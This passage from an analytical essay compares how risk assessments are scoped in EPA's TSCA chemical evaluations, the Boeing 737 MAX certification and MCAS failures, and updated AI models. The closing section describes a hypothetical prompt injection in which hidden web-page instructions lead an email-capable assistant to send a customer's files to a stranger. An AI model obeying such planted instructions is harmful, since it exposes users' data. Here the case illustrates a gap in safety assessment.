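EPA revised its procedure in May 2024. Under the new rule, an evaluation may not exclude any condition of use and must cover every route and pathway of exposure, including drinking water, which EPA had been able to leave out. But EPA can still vary the depth of its work. JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule* quotes the agency as saying that it may take "a more qualitative approach" to uses that contribute very little to the risk. The 1978 environmental rules treated minor issues in much the same way.

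EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule 16 months later, in September 2025, after President Trump had returned to office. In *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025), the agency argued that the 2024 changes might not reflect the best reading of the statute and might prevent it from finishing evaluations on time. It proposed to drop the duty to consider every condition of use and every exposure pathway.

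Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026), in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, explain that EPA could then exclude uses and exposures that are unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. According to Mondaq's *EPA To Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework For Existing Chemicals In 2026*, it could also exclude pathways that its other programmes have addressed or are addressing. The words "are addressing" are worrying after 1,4-dioxane, because a programme can work on a problem for years without setting a limit.

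The concern about deadlines is genuine, since EPA has missed them. But the 2024 rule already let the agency deal with minor uses quickly, and EPA would need at least some analysis to show that a use is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk.

In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit settled part of the argument in EPA's favour, although EPA formally lost the case. *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* concerned a 2024 rule that would have phased out most uses of methylene chloride. EPA had based the rule on a single finding that the chemical was dangerous as a whole. The judges held that the Act requires a separate finding for each condition of use, and struck down the finding and the rule. They also held that EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable, whereas the Act must allow some, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*.

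This supports EPA's plan to return to separate findings, which could bring back the problem of the cleaner with three products. It may not support the plan to leave uses out. If the Act clearly requires EPA to assess the risk of each condition of use, as the court held, it is hard to see how EPA could skip some of them. But the judges were not asked that question, so the government can argue that they did not answer it.

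EPA sent its final rule to the White House budget office for review on 4 November 2026, and Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) described the review as still pending on 23 November. The review can normally take up to 90 days, until early February 2027. EPA has not published the final text, so it is unclear how much of the plan to narrow the scope remains. Until it does, the 2024 procedure stays in the regulations, although it conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's decision.

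### What made correction possible, and what it cost

The objectors could attack the exclusion of old asbestos without waiting for a finished assessment because EPA had published the exclusion, with reasons, before doing the evaluation. But publication alone would have achieved little. OpenAI also published its decision to drop persuasion, and its critics could only complain. EPA's critics had a statute, TSCA, that defined what belonged in scope and allowed any person to challenge a rule made under it in court within 60 days. EPA conceded that the groups had the right to sue over legacy uses.

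Public comment helped less directly. EPA received 30,434 comments on its 2024 rule but counted only 90 as unique and relevant, because nearly all the rest were copies of form letters (EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024)). Still, a court can later use a good comment as evidence. In the methylene chloride case, companies had told EPA that their workers wore adequate protective equipment. EPA assumed otherwise, and the Fifth Circuit relied on those comments when it ruled against the agency.

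That case also shows that industry can benefit from these rights. In 2026 industry used the phrase "conditions of use" to bring respirators and gloves into scope, as environmental groups had done in 2019 for old asbestos. Counting this equipment makes a chemical look safer. EPA now has to reconsider its 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride, its revised finding from 2022 and its 2024 rule. According to National Law Review, the agency may also have to reopen evaluations of other chemicals.

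In May 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the chemical decaBDE because EPA had not adequately dealt with exposure through waste disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. The rule stays in force in the meantime. An agency that faces one court worried about omissions and another worried about overreach will probably spend much of its time on legal defence.

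The procedure has been slow and unstable. The groups' lawsuit over the 2017 rule took more than two years, and the rule now under review will be the third version since 2016. Companies and EPA staff have to relearn what an evaluation covers each time the rule changes. The statute could change too. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reported in 2026 that committees in both houses of Congress had drafted significant changes to the Act, while other members had introduced bills to ban the remaining uses of asbestos and give EPA more duties during risk evaluation.

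For asbestos, these drawbacks were probably worth accepting. The material stays in a building for decades, so a finding four years late can still protect the people who renovate or demolish the building.

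## The Boeing 737 MAX and assessment limited to what changed

EPA wrote the scope of its asbestos evaluation itself and published what it left out, so opponents could challenge the exclusions in court. Outsiders had no such opportunity when Boeing updated its 737 airliner. Boeing knew far more about the design than the regulator did, and Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

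### The changed product rule

An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer that alters an approved design can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737.

The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend towards fewer new designs and more repeated changes to old ones. It required applicants to show that the "changed product" met the applicable standards. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement to the change itself and the areas it affects. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA said it wanted to "accurately limit the scope of compliance responsibility"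 and that the new wording matched its existing practice. Boeing had applied to certify the MAX some months before the 2012 amendment.

Even a changed area does not always have to meet the latest standards. eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, the government's online text of the rule, allows older ones in three cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
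- Meeting the latest standard would add little safety or would be impractical.

The FAA found the MAX significantly different from its predecessor, the 737 NG. Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes and mentioned MCAS briefly. But the FAA's finding did not bring parts the changes did not affect into scope, and Boeing could still argue that some standards were impractical.

Boeing sought an exception for a display that ranks faults by urgency, which new airliners have commonly had since 1982. An internal Boeing presentation warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and planned how to present the cost to the FAA. The agency granted the exception. These documents appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic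 staff. The report adds that some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

There is a good case for the rule, since engineers learn very little from retesting an unaltered cabin door. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule and that it worked for separate, self-contained changes, but that the rule did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or how pilots would cope with them.

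### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in industry. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked compliance on the agency's behalf while remaining Boeing employees. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because manufacturers employ specialists regulators could not easily hire.

Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

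The agency at first kept the authority to approve the two main safety analyses related to MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, after rejecting a version that needed corrections. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review argued that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

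### How MCAS changed

The MAX has larger engines than the NG, mounted further forward and higher, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. That version acted only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

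Aircraft engineers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe failures must be less likely. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in less usual flight conditions. The probability of a hazardous failure must be at most one in 10 million.

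Boeing met that figure partly by factoring in a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000, and the combined probability would still be one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard industry approach. A catastrophic rating would have required a probability of one in a billion and, under FAA guidance, a design that no single failure could defeat.

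Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. MCAS no longer required a high G-force to activate, so one false sensor reading could set it off in ordinary flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected its last movement. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

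About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew.

Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the wider operating range of MCAS, and it spread its description of the system over several documents that went to separate groups at the FAA. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the expansion many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Some communications did mention the expansion.

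### What nobody assessed

The MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensors as the NG, and none of its changes affected them, so they were out of scope under the rule. But the new software depended on them, so a false reading could now move the tail. The rule did not require anyone to check which old parts could affect a change, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding that requirement.

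The more powerful version of MCAS was also missing from the safety analysis. Boeing had analysed revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

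A broader Boeing study of combined failures covered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the study after adding MCAS. In that study, Boeing did not separately analyze the simpler failure of a false reading from one sensor, which occurred in both crashes.

Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment that pilots use, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would interact with it. Internal records suggest one reason MCAS attracted so little attention. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed.

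Boeing points out that the team kept using the name MCAS, and the House report accepts that the description was technically accurate, but the description still made closer scrutiny less likely. The FAA uses issue papers to work through difficult points. It opened 88 of them on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The review team believed that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

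### What Boeing assessed on wrong assumptions

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought pilots could handle.

The redesign made this assumption much more important. At that speed, MCAS reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. Reaching the new limit of 2.5 degrees took more than nine seconds, so each second the pilot delayed after the fourth made the situation worse.

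The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure, and research on airline pilots had found substantially longer response times. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

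Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the stabiliser each time. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times while other alarms distracted the crew.

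People inside Boeing did raise some of the right questions. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, a colleague answered a similar question by saying that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash.

Missing analysis and wrong assumptions need different remedies. A wider scope would have put the sensor and the software into the same study, but the results could still have been reassuring if the study had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The two problems also reinforced each other, because Boeing had less reason to analyse a new failure if it expected the crew to correct it.

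Other factors contributed to the crashes. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. US and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report on the second crash paid too little attention to the crew's actions. But the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same failure, and they regained control only after a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told them which switches to use.

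### Corrections after the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a runaway stabiliser procedure to the flight manual, but the MAX kept flying. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

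An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no "noncompliances". Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would therefore not have been enough.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which closely addresses what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command. They must explain how the system might fail and report later changes to it. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature. The agency also approves the individual employees who act for it, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work.

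In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule on system safety assessments. It sets common criteria for aircraft systems and states in the regulation itself that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended changes of this kind in 2001. But the ban applies only to failures rated catastrophic, and Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS below that level, so the rule alone might not have forced it to use a second sensor.

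The Act directed the FAA to work with other countries on revising the changed product rule, but on 17 August 2026 the rule's text in the eCFR still covered only "the change and areas affected by the change". The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended treating the whole aircraft as affected until the manufacturer showed otherwise.

Delegation also remained a concern. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, but that retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions on pay. Congress weakened one of the reforms in December 2022 by allowing two more versions of the MAX to be certified without the modern alerting display, though it required other safety improvements in return.

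### Updated AI models

AI developers can make a similar mistake when they rely on an earlier model's results, which the EU Code allows under certain conditions for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads web pages and summarises them. Its testers find that hidden instructions on a page can distort a summary and rate the harm as minor. An update then lets the assistant send email. The company has not changed how the assistant reads pages, so it reuses the old rating. But the same hidden instructions could now make the assistant send a customer's files to a stranger. As with the sensor on the MAX, a part with an old weakness has become dangerous because a new function relies on it.

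An AI developer has weaker grounds than Boeing had for relying on earlier results and treating anything as unaffected by a change. An airliner has a fixed purpose and flies within known limits of speed and altitude. Airlines had flown 737s for more than 40 years by the time Boeing announced the MAX, so engineers had long accident records for judging old parts. A developer may have only a few months of experience with the previous model, and customers may use the new one for tasks that nobody tried before. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to alter, whereas an engineer can inspect a sensor and confirm that it is the same part. However, a developer can usually repeat its automated tests for much less than the cost of a flight-test programme.
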